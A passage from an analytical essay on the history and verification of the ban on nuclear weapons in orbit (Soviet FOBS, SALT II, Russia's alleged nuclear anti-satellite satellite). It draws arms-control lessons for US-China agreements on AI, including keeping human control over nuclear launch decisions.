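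Welsh was right about the physics. Keeny based his answer on the treaty's purpose, in a memo filed with McNamara's transcript. The negotiators had wanted to stop governments from stationing bombs overhead in peacetime for terror or blackmail, and had deliberately chosen not to restrict missiles. FOBS would stay on the ground until war, so he saw it as an extension of the ICBM problem.

Keeny nevertheless thought that McNamara had drawn too sharp a line at one orbit. The Soviet system could clearly complete several orbits. Testing it that way without a warhead would still be legal, but McNamara's words implied otherwise. Keeny doubted that the government had thought through how it would react to such a test, and he advised it to play down the distinction.

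A week after the press conference, the State Department sent embassies all three reasons. It also told them that a test with a live warhead would be legal if the warhead came down before completing an orbit. The Space Review describes this as the administration overruling the department. The department may already have been divided, since Keeny had consulted Raymond Garthoff and the department's legal adviser, Leonard Meeker, and believed that both would agree with him.

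The third reason has the firmest basis in the text, since Article IV has no rule on development or testing. The absence of a warhead made the legal question easy, but it was hard to confirm. Vance had testified in April that the United States could not tell whether a single satellite was armed, so having "no evidence" of a warhead was weaker support for its absence than it seemed. Officials inferred that the Soviet Union would not risk a live bomb on a test flight, which was plausible because a dummy would have worked as well.

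The State Department told its embassies that, under the same reading, the treaty would not stop the United States from developing and deploying its own FOBS if Washington changed its mind about the weapon's value. The department had been stricter that June about a reported Pentagon idea for nuclear-armed missile defences in orbit. It concluded internally that even defensive weapons like these would violate the treaty, because they would stay in space permanently. The two positions were consistent on what mattered most to Keeny, which was whether nuclear weapons would be stationed in orbit during peacetime.

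Washington also had a diplomatic reason to rule leniently. The United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would limit the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries, and both considered it far more important than the rules on orbits. The Space Review concludes that Washington's need for Soviet cooperation on that treaty influenced the ruling more than the wording of Article IV did. According to a cable from the American embassy in Bonn, a West German official thought FOBS "did not bode well" for Soviet intentions in those talks and wondered why Washington had announced that the weapon was legal.

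The diplomatic motive is likely, but Keeny's legal case did not depend on it. In a statement he drafted for Senator Cooper, he also argued for restraint on the grounds that accusations the government could not prove would damage the space treaty and invite the charge that Washington was using it for political advantage.

In a Senate speech of 6 November, reprinted in the CIA's *The Orbital Bombing System* (1967), Thurmond instead used the announcement to demand a large missile defence that could cover every direction. He recalled that two years earlier the Soviet news agency Tass had described warheads that could strike "on the first or any other orbit". If Tass was right, the Soviet Union already had in mind a use that even McNamara would have called a violation.

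The American ruling has lasted. In March 2018, when President Vladimir Putin presented a new missile that could apparently attack over the South Pole in the same way, the State Department accused Russia of violating another arms treaty but not Article IV.

### Deployment, SALT II and retirement

The Soviet Union put its first FOBS missiles on duty in 1969 and eventually had 18 launchers, all at the Tyuratam test range in Kazakhstan. Eighteen warheads could not have hit all of the roughly 40 bomber bases that McNamara had thought they were meant to attack. Eighteen is close to the number Ginsburgh's opening attack would have needed, though that may be a coincidence. No evidence has emerged that the Soviet Union ever used the system to put a live warhead into orbit.

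The weapon soon lost its main advantage. From the early 1970s, American satellites with infrared sensors could detect the heat of a missile launch, whichever direction the missile then flew.

The two governments closed the legal gap in SALT II, the treaty limiting long-range nuclear forces that they signed in June 1979. It prohibited the development, testing and deployment of systems for placing nuclear weapons in orbit, "including fractional orbital missiles". Negotiators probably would not have added those words if they had thought Article IV already covered FOBS. The new ban also applied to the stages before orbit, which the space treaty had left unrestricted, and where each side could check compliance by watching test flights and counting silos from above. Under an agreed understanding, the Soviet Union was to dismantle or destroy 12 of the 18 launchers and could convert the other six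 for testing modernised missiles.

The United States never ratified SALT II, but both governments said they would not undercut it. The Soviet Union withdrew its FOBS missiles from service in 1983.

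## Russia's reported nuclear anti-satellite weapon

The American officials who defended the treaty in 1967 could accept the risk of one hidden bomb in orbit because it would hardly have changed the military balance. Since February 2024, the United States has accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon that would attack satellites instead of cities, and a single weapon of this kind could do enormous damage.

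### The accusation and the denial

In February 2024 Mike Turner, chair of the US House intelligence committee, asked President Biden to declassify information about a "serious national security threat" from Russia. The next day John Kirby, a White House spokesman, called the Russian programme "troubling" but said that nobody was in immediate danger. In *Is it time for a new Outer Space Treaty?*, Tingley quotes Kirby as adding that the weapon could not attack people or cause destruction on Earth. Later that year Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said publicly that Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon, which President Putin denied.

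American officials connected the programme with Cosmos 2553, a satellite that Russia launched in February 2022, shortly before invading Ukraine. It orbits at about 2,000 kilometres, inside the inner radiation belt. Russian officials said it would test equipment under radiation, according to Meduza's *Western intelligence services say Russia could put satellite with nuclear warhead* (2026). *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with Cosmic Protons* (Danagoulian, 2025) reports that the United States asserted it might carry parts of a nuclear weapon for testing. The orbit fits both accounts, since designers of either a weapon or an ordinary satellite would want to know how their electronics cope with radiation. The satellite may have failed in late 2024.

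In April 2024 Russia vetoed a UN Security Council resolution reaffirming that parties to the Outer Space Treaty must not place nuclear weapons in orbit. China abstained. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (Huber, 2026) considers the veto more significant than the speculation about Cosmos 2553. If Russia meant to comply with the treaty, voting for the resolution would not have restricted it further. But Russia and China had proposed a treaty in 2008 against placing any weapon in orbit, which the United States opposed. In May 2024 the Security Council also rejected a Russian resolution on banning weapons in space. Russia may have been holding out for the wider ban, so the veto is weak evidence that it planned to deploy a nuclear weapon.

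The US Defense Intelligence Agency repeated the accusation in its 2025 threat assessment and again in an October 2026 report, where it warned of "rapid and sudden loss or degradation of thousands of satellites" (quoted in David, 2026, *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds*).

On 23 November 2026 the German broadcasters WDR and NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that Western intelligence services believed a nuclear-armed satellite called Sputnik-S had stood fully built near Moscow for several years. According to the reports, the services had warned in early November that Russia could launch it within 60 days, a period that runs into January 2027.

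The German articles rely on unnamed sources. Lewis (2026) points out in *Russia May launch Sputnik-S in December* that they do not preserve the wording of the original warnings or give the analysts' level of confidence. In different places they report that Russia "could" launch the satellite, that Western services "assume" it intends to, and that it "apparently plans" to. The first claim is about Russia's abilities and the other two are about its intentions, which are much harder to establish.

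The German government took the reports "very seriously" but would not confirm them (Cook, 2026, *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?*). The Russian embassy in Berlin called such accusations propaganda, and the Kremlin's spokesman said the reports were hardly worth taking seriously. Pavel Podvig, an independent expert on Russian nuclear forces, did not think there was evidence that Russia was putting "anything nuclear in orbit" (Cole, *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?*).

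### Why one weapon could be enough

A nuclear weapon meant to destroy satellites avoids the delays and inaccuracy of the 1960s bombardment satellite because it explodes in orbit instead of having to hit a target on the ground. Electrons from the explosion would spread around the planet within hours, as those from Starfish Prime did.

Estimates of the damage cover different periods. Huber writes that one explosion would immediately reach about 20 per cent of low orbit, and that trapped electrons could damage satellites for months or years. Experts cited by Meduza expect about a third of low-orbit satellites to fail within hours or days. A Defense Threat Reduction Agency study quoted by Porteous concluded that a single explosion could, within weeks to months, disable every low-orbit satellite that lacks special protection. The longer-term figures are less certain because the effects of trapped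 radiation are hard to predict.

Large satellite constellations have made nuclear anti-satellite weapons more attractive. SpaceX's Starlink internet network, which Ukraine's army uses on the battlefield, had 7,852 working satellites in March 2026. Destroying them one at a time would barely affect the service. Russia appears to have tested non-nuclear weapons for such attacks. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* lists probable prototypes that Russia put into low orbit in 2017, 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2025. Article IV permits these weapons.

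Russia also has fewer satellites to lose. In November 2026 its prime minister said it had almost 400, according to the state news outlet Vesti (Shafirko 2026, *В НАТО обсуждают возможный запуск российского ядерного "Спутника-С"*). Even if all of them were in low orbit, they would be only about 3 per cent of the more than 13,000 satellites there. Satellite counts are a rough measure of dependence, but American forces use satellites to communicate, navigate, detect missile launches and guide weapons. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Pentagon officials said in July 2024 that Russia wanted an "asymmetric" weapon because its conventional forces were weaker than NATO's.

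William Alberque, a former head of NATO's nuclear non-proliferation centre, told Cook that an explosion would probably also destroy the satellite constellations of Russia and its allies, including China. Chinese military analysts want a constellation to match Starlink, and China will have more reason to object to such a weapon as its satellite fleet grows.

None of this explains why Russia would keep the weapon in orbit. A missile launched from the ground could carry the same warhead to the same height, as a Thor rocket did in the Starfish Prime test, and Article IV would let Russia keep that missile ready. Huber suggests that a weapon already in orbit could appeal to a country facing effective missile defences, especially ones based in space. It could also frighten other countries in peacetime, as American analysts in 1963 expected an orbiting Soviet bomb to do.

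The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026) argues that Golden Dome, a planned American missile defence system, has encouraged Russia to invest in nuclear weapons against large satellite constellations. But Golden Dome cannot have started the programme, because the United States accused Russia of developing such a weapon almost a year before President Trump ordered Golden Dome in January 2025. The paper also describes an older motive, which is that Soviet and Russian planners have long treated destroying American satellites as part of a nuclear war.

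The change in targets also undermines the American case for doing without inspection, which relied on a large force being harder to hide than a single bomb. The difficulty of hiding a large force is no longer reassuring if one weapon is militarily significant. Counting satellites does not help much either, because almost 17,000 are in orbit.

### What a state can do about a suspected breach

According to Porteous, Sullivan accused Russia of violating the treaty by developing the weapon, but Article IV does not forbid development. If Sputnik-S exists and is stored near Moscow, it is legal there. Cosmos 2553 would also be legal if it carried only some parts of a weapon, by the reasoning the United States applied to Soviet FOBS tests in 1967.

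Russia could refuse a request to observe the launch under Article X. Article IX allows a state to request consultations if it has reason to believe that another state's planned activity in space could interfere harmfully with its own. The article sets no deadline for these talks and does not require the suspected state to open its satellite to inspection.

The treaty also has no penalties. Sharon Squassoni, a specialist in nuclear risks at George Washington University, told Tingley that states could sanction Russia, but that China would probably veto United Nations sanctions. Russia also has a veto. Squassoni doubted that the United States would share enough secret intelligence to persuade other governments.

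### Looking for a warhead in orbit

To prove a breach, a state would have to show what was inside the satellite. Two recent studies suggest ways to do this, but both rely on computer simulations, and neither proposed system has flown.

Danagoulian, a nuclear scientist at MIT, proposes detecting a nuclear weapon in orbit by using the radiation already there. Fast protons in the inner radiation belt would strike the uranium case of a thermonuclear weapon and knock out neutrons. An ordinary satellite, made mostly of light materials, would give off very few. A small inspecting satellite would carry two detector panels, each 30 centimetres square, and use a neutron's path between them to work out whether the neutron came from the suspect satellite.

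The signal is faint. By Danagoulian's figures, about seven neutrons an hour would reach a detector 4 kilometres away, and it would register one roughly every 35 hours. The inspector would need 7.2 days to have a 99 per cent chance of registering at least one. Because the neutrons spread out in all directions, the time rises with the square of the distance *d*:

time = 7.2 days × (*d* / 4 km)²

The inspector would need 45 days at 10 kilometres and more than 12 years at 100 kilometres. Over those 12 years, background radiation could produce more false counts than the weapon produced real ones. This detector's useful range is a few kilometres, although Porteous writes that modern sensors can detect nuclear materials "from significant distances". Ten inspectors working together would cut the time at 4 kilometres to about 15 hours.

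Danagoulian chose 4 kilometres partly because satellites have come that close before without causing a serious political crisis. In 2022, for example, a Russian satellite passed a commercial Intelsat satellite at that distance. Russia might react differently to an inspection satellite that stayed near one of its military satellites for a week. The method also assumes that the weapon has no shielding, and it works best in the inner belt. Most satellites fly lower, where there are far fewer fast protons.

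Huber, a physicist at Virginia Tech, studied the harder problem of a warhead hidden in a large constellation. His inspecting satellite would fire a beam of high-energy photons to split uranium or plutonium nuclei, which releases neutrons. In a warhead, the surrounding high explosive slows many of these neutrons, distinguishing them from the faster ones the beam would produce in an ordinary satellite.

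Distance limits this method too. Normally both the beam and the returning neutrons spread out, so doubling the distance cuts the signal by a factor of 16. Huber's beam is narrow enough to fall entirely on a Starlink satellite up to about 4.4 kilometres away. Within that range only the spread of the neutrons weakens the signal, so doubling the distance cuts it by a factor of four.

Huber calculated that 69 inspectors could check all 7,852 Starlink satellites in five years, with a 90 per cent chance of finding a single warhead. Seventeen could check a random tenth of the fleet, which would give a 37 per cent chance of catching a state that hid five warheads. If the state hid only one, the chance would fall to 9 per cent, because the warhead would have to be in the sample and the inspectors would have to detect it. Five years is also too long if a weapon can be ready for use soon after launch,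 as the reports about Sputnik-S suggest.

Satellite owners would have to agree to Huber's inspections, since the inspectors must come close and expose the satellites to a small dose of radiation. The method also needs a powerful laser that nobody has yet qualified for spaceflight. Danagoulian's detector picks up neutrons without irradiating the satellite, so a state could use it without permission, though at some risk of escalation.

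The experts who met in Geneva in May 2026 thought no single method would be enough. According to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, they also discussed inspections at launch sites, which could find a weapon before it became dangerous. Some participants worried that adversaries would dismiss an American-led inspection as rigged, and suggested sharing the technology or the data with neutral countries.

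### Similar damage without a nuclear explosion

A state might try to avoid violating Article IV by doing similar damage with a conventional weapon. In late December 2025, news emerged that intelligence services suspected Russia of developing one that would scatter hundreds of thousands of dense pellets through an orbital region. The pellets could disable many satellites, and many of the pellets would be too small to track.

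Louisa Handel-Mazzetti, a legal scholar at the Royal Netherlands Defence Academy, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Nuclear* (2026) that a pellet weapon could be a weapon of mass destruction even if it killed nobody. A 1948 United Nations definition of the term included future weapons with "characteristics comparable in destructive effect" to those of the atomic bomb. In space, she reasons, that effect should be judged by how many satellites a weapon would disable and how long it would make an orbit unusable.

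The 1948 definition supports her view that the term can cover new kinds of weapon. Her extension of it from weapons that kill many people to weapons that damage many satellites is harder to defend, because the definition compares weapons with atomic bombs and with lethal chemical and biological weapons, which governments feared mainly for the people they could kill. States have also generally understood Article IV to allow conventional weapons in orbit. If they accepted her reading, they would have to decide how much damage counts as mass destruction, whereas the treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit by name, whatever their effects.

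Even on her reading, Article IV would not ban a missile that released the pellets on its way through space, though a satellite that carried them in orbit could violate it. The UN Charter's rules on force would still apply to the use of either weapon.

### Is the ban still holding?

The public evidence includes the orbit of Cosmos 2553, Russia's statements and its veto. None of it shows that Russia has put a nuclear weapon in orbit. The evidence that it is building one comes mainly from intelligence that the United States and its allies have not published. Several Western governments and agencies treat the danger as real, which is some evidence for it, but they may be relying on the same sources.

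As far as was publicly known in late November 2026, the ban was holding, though under more strain than in the 1960s. Russia denied the accusations and remained a party to the treaty, although it could have withdrawn on a year's notice. If Sputnik-S has been ready for years, Russia may have held off launching it out of respect for the treaty, but also possibly because of technical problems, fear of damaging Russian and Chinese satellites, or a decision to save the weapon for a crisis.

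A launch might not show that the ban had failed, because Russia could describe the satellite as scientific and other countries might have no public proof that it was armed. If Russia openly claimed a right to put nuclear weapons in orbit, that would be much clearer evidence.

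## Which explanation of the ban holds up

The orbital ban's lessons for AI depend on why the superpowers accepted it. If they merely gave up a weapon of little use, the ban offers little encouragement for limiting a technology as useful as AI. It is a more encouraging precedent if political leadership or shared beliefs about space restrained them.

### Harding's case and the sceptic's reply

Verity Harding argued in *Lessons from history* (2020) that the Outer Space Treaty shows what political leadership can achieve with a new technology, even between hostile powers. She was the first global head of policy at the AI company DeepMind and now directs the AI & Geopolitics Project at Cambridge University.

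Harding points out that the superpowers agreed on the treaty in a period "at least as unsafe and complicated" as 2020. In her account, Kennedy's goal of a Moon landing pushed politicians to make policy for a young technology. The negotiators wrote a short text on what they could agree on, without trying to foresee every problem, so basic rules were in place before anyone landed on the Moon. Harding considers this narrow scope a strength, though she accepts that the drafters did not expect cheap launches or companies such as SpaceX.

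Harding does not expect governments to copy the treaty. In *What are the geopolitical implications of AI?* (2023), she credited Eisenhower and Kennedy with "genuine leadership". She thought a United Nations treaty on AI unlikely, but suggested that countries could still jointly reject the worst uses of AI, such as lethal autonomous weapons. In June 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, she urged policymakers to compare AI with the space race instead of an arms race. She warned that leaders who believe they are in a life-or-death race will act accordingly, although nobody knows where the finish line is.

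Her critics doubt both her history and her comparison with AI. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, a review of her book *AI Needs You*, Chesterman (2026) finds a strong element of the "great man of history" in her account of three American presidents. He also thinks she exaggerates in calling AI "a blank sheet for global norms". Zia Khan of the Rockefeller Foundation told Quartz that algorithms, unlike the rockets of the 1960s, are already everywhere. Khan also expected fixed rules to go out of date and wanted a body that could revise them.

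A sceptic can go further and say that states gave up only weapons they did not want. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study from a Washington think tank, gives this view some support. It concludes that whether states want to limit a weapon depends more on its military value than on anything else, and that most of the successful bans cover weapons that are not very effective.

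The sceptic's claim is too strong as a general rule. In the 1920s and 1930s the great powers limited battleships, which their navies prized. Most armies have refrained from using poison gas even though, as CNAS notes, the threat of it alone makes enemy troops fight in masks that restrict their breathing and spoil their aim.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of putting bombs in orbit, so it is not quite true that nobody wanted them there. Kennedy overruled the Chiefs after questioning his civilian advisers' first answer. This supports Harding, but leadership may have been necessary in 1963 without being enough. Kennedy's decision produced no agreement for a year, until the Soviet Union stopped asking for concessions on American bases. President Carter later made it official policy to seek a verifiable ban on anti-satellite weapons, but did not get one.

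### What each explanation can account for

The United States had no programme to deploy orbital bombs because they had little value. But their low value does not explain why Gromyko turned down a separate ban in October 1962 and offered one in September 1963, since the weapon was just as poor on both dates. It also does not explain why two governments would bother to ban something that neither meant to build.

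Fear of a costly competition helps to explain the second point. Suppose an orbital force costs each side 5 units a year. If only one side has such a force, that side gains 3 in prestige and military advantage, and the other loses 8. If both have one, the advantages cancel and each side is 5 worse off than if neither had one.

Neither side would build first, because it would lose 5 to gain 3. But a side that expects its rival to build will build too, because losing 5 is better than losing 8. A promise can help even if nobody enforces it, since each side wants to keep it as long as it expects the other to do the same. If the gain from having the only force were 7 instead of 3, each side would want to build whatever the other did, and a promise alone would not stop them.

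American policy resembled the example with the lower gain. Gilpatric said in 1962 that the United States had no plan to put bombs in orbit but would do so if the Soviet Union did. Soviet leaders may have reasoned the same way, though the available records do not show it.

Washington could accept the ban because it could detect a large breach, but this does not explain why officials came to favour it. The NSAM 156 Committee reversed its advice within months in 1962 without gaining any new way to find a warhead in orbit. Apparently its members had changed their minds about how much certainty they needed. The preface to Krass's *Verification* (1985) notes that arguments about verification often hide disagreement about whether arms control is desirable at all.

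The wish to protect spy satellites explains the ban's form better than it explains why the two countries agreed to a ban. It gave Washington a strong reason to avoid inspection. According to *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security*, the Kennedy administration also wanted rules that would protect the military uses of space it favored, and a ban on bombs still allowed cameras. But Soviet complaints about the satellites had largely stopped before Moscow accepted the ban, so the satellites did not depend on the ban.

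Both governments wanted to look peaceful throughout these years, so this desire poorly explains why they agreed in 1963. Khrushchev also wanted to frighten people, as his boasts about orbital weapons showed. Concern for appearances better explains why the two governments made their promises in public and why Rusk did not want to leave the resolution to Mexico or Canada.

Beliefs about how states should behave in space did not stop either side from exploding bombs there in 1962 or building anti-satellite weapons later. Porteous argues that the treaty came about because states recognized that nuclear weapons in space could do lasting damage to everyone's satellites. This explains the test ban better than it explains Article IV, because a bombardment satellite would have sent its bomb down to explode near the ground.

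Such beliefs may have done more to preserve the ban than to create it. CNAS finds that successful agreements often build on earlier ones, and the orbital ban grew from two declarations into a resolution and then a treaty in less than four years. When the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon for use in space, Putin denied it instead of claiming a right to deploy one. That suggests he saw some disadvantage in openly rejecting the ban.

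### When no level of inspection works

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals do not agree to limit arms more often, since arming is expensive and an agreement should often leave them better off. The usual explanation is fear of cheating. A state could remove that fear by letting inspectors see everything, but Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse because the inspectors would learn too much.

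Their model has one state that might arm and another that watches it:

1. An attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. Success is worth *G* to the arming state.
2. A deal spares both sides the cost of an arms race or war. The watching state can offer the arming state up to *S* of this saving as a reward for keeping the deal.
3. The arming state loses the reward if its cheating comes to light. This happens if it succeeds, because the new weapon then becomes known, or if the other side detects a failed attempt, which it does with probability τ.

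If we leave out the discount that Coe and Vaynman apply to future gains, cheating does not pay when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

The left side is the expected loss from being caught, and the right side is the expected gain from arming. The table uses invented numbers, with *S* = 10, λ = 0.2 and *k* = 2, to show how the need for detection rises with the value of the weapon.

| Value of success (*G*) | Would the state arm without a deal? | Detection needed to keep it to a deal |
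|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | No deal needed |
| 20 | Yes | None |
| 30 | Yes | 25% |
| 50 | Yes | 75% |

When success is worth 20, a deal changes the state's behaviour even though nobody is watching, because the finished weapon would reveal the breach. Assuming that the weapon would reveal the breach is reasonable if it is meant to frighten a rival, because the rival has to know about it, but less reasonable if it is meant for a surprise attack.

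If the watching state can detect enough with its own satellites and spies, the two states can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, which needs no inspectors. Otherwise the arming state has to open itself to inspection and faces the transparency-security trade-off. If inspections reveal too much, the watching state would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal.

No level of inspection works if deterring cheating takes more access than the arming state can safely allow. Suppose a deal requires a 75 per cent chance of detection, but the most access the state can safely give would provide only 60 per cent. Cheating would still be worthwhile at that level, and giving inspectors enough access to reach 75 per cent would leave the state exposed.

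Coe and Vaynman expect this problem to be worst when the forbidden item is small, quick to produce, easy to mistake for something permitted or close to other secrets. Their starkest example is Iraq, where inspectors looking for banned weapons needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that both hid weapons programmes and guarded him. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed inspections even though it had ended its weapons programmes by 1996.

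Better technology can reduce how much inspections reveal about permitted weapons. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated a class of land-based American and Soviet missiles. To monitor one missile factory, American officials devised a sensor that could detect banned missiles leaving the plant without revealing the details of permitted missiles made there. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, if inspections revealed only whether each side was complying, rivals could make a deal however great the temptation to cheat.

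Orbital weapons had little value, so the temptation to cheat was small. Radar could detect launches, and inspection would have exposed other secrets. The theory therefore explains why a ban was possible in 1963 only without inspection.

Coe and Vaynman's theory cannot show that the ban changed anything, because it sets aside cases in which a state would not arm even without a deal. The sceptic argues that orbital bombs were such a case. The Joint Chiefs' interest and the prestige that Moscow might have gained suggest that the bombs had slightly more value than that, perhaps enough for a promise to matter but not enough to require close monitoring. By the same reasoning, a ban on nuclear anti-satellite weapons would require much closer monitoring.

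### Which technologies are easier to limit

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask which technologies make agreements hard to check. They consider two factors. The first is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, judging by appearance, development, patterns of deployment and the time needed to convert one into the other. The second is how deeply the armed forces and the civilian economy have integrated the technology. The more widely a country uses a technology, the more an inspector checking it may learn about the country's other weapons and industries.

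They combine the two measures and apply them to 24 military technologies:

| | Few uses | Widely integrated |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Best prospects for agreement: ICBMs since 1970, space technology until 1970 | Inspection is risky but often unnecessary: warships, aircraft |
| Hard to distinguish | Inspection is needed but tolerable: nuclear technology, chemical weapons | Worst prospects, the "dead zone": cyber weapons, drones, space technology since 1970 |

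In assessing early space technology, Vaynman and Volpe rely on a 1966 American judgement about how hard it would be to hide a Soviet programme of orbital bombs. That judgement did not apply to a single armed satellite. To check compliance with Article IV, outsiders also have to distinguish nuclear weapons from other military payloads, such as cameras, and not just military satellites from civilian ones.

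Their measure of integration also fits the orbital ban imperfectly. Satellites had few uses in the early 1960s, which should have made inspection tolerable, but the United States was unwilling to expose its spy satellites. Coe and Vaynman explain this refusal better because they consider the nearby secrets that inspection could reveal, which can be important even when a technology has few uses.

Researchers have also given two explanations for why missile agreements succeeded in the 1970s after a proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe emphasise that ICBMs had moved into silos and no longer looked like rockets for launching spacecraft. Both changes happened in the same few years, so it is hard to tell from this case which mattered more.

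Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the "dead zone" and suggest that governments focus on harmful behaviour instead of limiting what others may possess. They acknowledge that states could then respond only after the damage was done. CNAS agrees that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible, but thinks limits on particular uses are possible.

### Three other attempts at restraint

No treaty bans conventional anti-satellite weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union began talks on them in 1978 but disagreed about what counted as a weapon. Soviet negotiators wanted to include the planned American Space Shuttle because it would be able to approach a satellite and seize it with a robotic arm. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the failure of these and later talks to such problems of verification. Michael Gleason, a space policy analyst at the Aerospace Corporation, puts more weight on politics. He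 writes that in the 1980s the Reagan administration mainly wanted to protect its plans for missile defence in space, but publicly blamed verification. According to Live Science's *US military confirms weapons in orbit*, the United States acknowledged in September 2026 that it had put weapons in space, without saying what kind. The wish to look peaceful and the beliefs about space that surrounded the orbital ban did not prevent this, which supports the view that states keep weapons they find useful.

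The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development and possession of biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. The United States had already renounced them in 1969, partly because its nuclear weapons made them seem unnecessary. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat, but President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the programme had existed. A weapon can seem nearly worthless to one side and valuable to the other, so American views of orbital bombs are weak evidence of Soviet ones. Violations of the convention were also easier to conceal than violations of the orbital ban, because a laboratory is much easier to hide than a rocket launch.

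The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against long-range missiles, which the United States and the Soviet Union were both building. It allowed each side two sites with 100 interceptors apiece, reduced to one site by a 1974 amendment. Both governments feared that larger defences would lead the other to build more missiles to overwhelm them. The radars these defences needed took years to build and were visible from space. In 1983 American satellites discovered one that the Soviet Union was building near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty forbade it, and Moscow admitted the violation in 1989. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) argues that the treaty served people who wanted disarmament, stability or national advantage. The treaty is better evidence than the orbital ban that rivals can limit something they want, although the defences of the time worked poorly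 and the United States closed its only site in 1976. The United States left the treaty in 2002, when it wanted to build new defences.

### Does arms control work only between equals?

Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, applies a common claim about the Cold War to AI. On this view, arms control succeeds between equals, as when SALT II, START and New START set the same limits for both sides. The one exception is when a weaker state accepts a disadvantage because it cannot win the competition. Mahmood puts the American lead over China in AI at six to twelve months, and reports that policymakers in Washington want to extend it to as much as two years before negotiating. They hope China would then prefer an early deal to a worse one later.

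The United States and the Soviet Union had very unequal nuclear forces in 1963. The United States had about 28,000 warheads by its own later count, and the Soviet Union had about 4,200 by outside estimates. The gap was at least as wide in weapons that could reach the other country. By 1967 the United States had about 31,000 warheads and the Soviet Union about 8,300. Soviet successes in space did not make up for this weakness.

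The orbital ban therefore disproves the simple claim that only equals can agree. Mahmood also makes a narrower claim, that no two unequal states have limited a critical technology in a way that ended the leader's overall advantage or restricted the other side's development. The orbital ban fits this claim because the United States kept its lead in missiles and the Soviet Union remained free to catch up, as it roughly did by the early 1970s.

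Agreements also don't need identical limits. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed about 1,850 missiles and the United States about 850. An analysis in War on the Rocks questions the assumption that future agreements must preserve parity and symmetry. Vaynman and Volpe think China may refuse nuclear limits until it catches up, but they expect parity to help little where the technology makes compliance too hard to check.

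The weaker side may care more about whether a ban would keep it behind. The Soviet Union could accept the orbital ban without giving up the missiles it needed to catch up with the United States. A weaker country would find it much harder to accept a limit that prevented it from catching up, even if the same limit applied to both sides.

### The conditions to compare with AI

The most convincing explanation combines the low value of orbital bombs with the fear that one side might build them because the other did. A promise was acceptable because a large force could be detected, and it excluded inspectors to protect other secrets. Better relations after the Cuban crisis help explain the timing, and the wish to look peaceful helps explain why the promise was public. This explanation is weakest on Soviet motives.

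Parity does not belong among the conditions, because the ban succeeded without it. The ones that do are these:

1. Each side gains little from being the only one to break the ban, usually because it has another way to reach the same goal. In 1963 both had ICBMs.
2. Each side expects to be worse off if everyone does the forbidden thing than if nobody does.
3. The ban draws a narrow line that all sides understand in the same way. "No nuclear weapons in orbit" was fairly clear, although FOBS showed that even this line had a blurred edge.
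4. Outsiders can detect a breach large enough to matter, and can do so early enough to respond.
5. If detection from outside is not enough, inspectors can check compliance without learning secrets that would help a rival. The orbital ban did not meet this condition, but in the 1960s it did not need to.
6. Only a few parties have to agree, and their governments control everyone able to break the ban.
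7. The ban leaves each side free to continue the activities it values most, and does not stop the weaker side from catching up by other means.
8. Leaders on both sides have a political reason to agree at the same time.

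## What governments have agreed about AI since 2024

Since November 2024 the United States and China have made several short promises about AI, and in September 2026 six American technology companies made one at the White House. None of these promises is legally binding, and none lets one government inspect another's systems. The promise to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons is the most similar to the ban on bombs in orbit.

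### The Lima statement and the UN vote

President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House account, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's account contains a matching sentence. The two leaders also agreed that armed forces should develop AI "in a prudent and responsible manner".

This was already US policy. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Defense Department had promised to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on nuclear use. That wording is broader than the Lima sentence because it covers the information that reaches a president as well as the decision. Britain and France made a similar promise that year.

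In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of building AI into nuclear command, control and communications, the sensors, computers, staff and radio links through which leaders learn of an attack and send orders. More than 110 states voted for it, but the United States and Russia were among the few that voted against. A government can oppose such a text without wanting machines to launch missiles. It may, for instance, not want states without nuclear weapons to set the rules. Still, the United States and the Soviet Union had both supported the 1963 resolution on orbital weapons.

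### Three summits in 2026

President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) records an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts and found that they meant different things by stability. Washington publicized business deals, while Beijing promoted a doctrine for the whole relationship.

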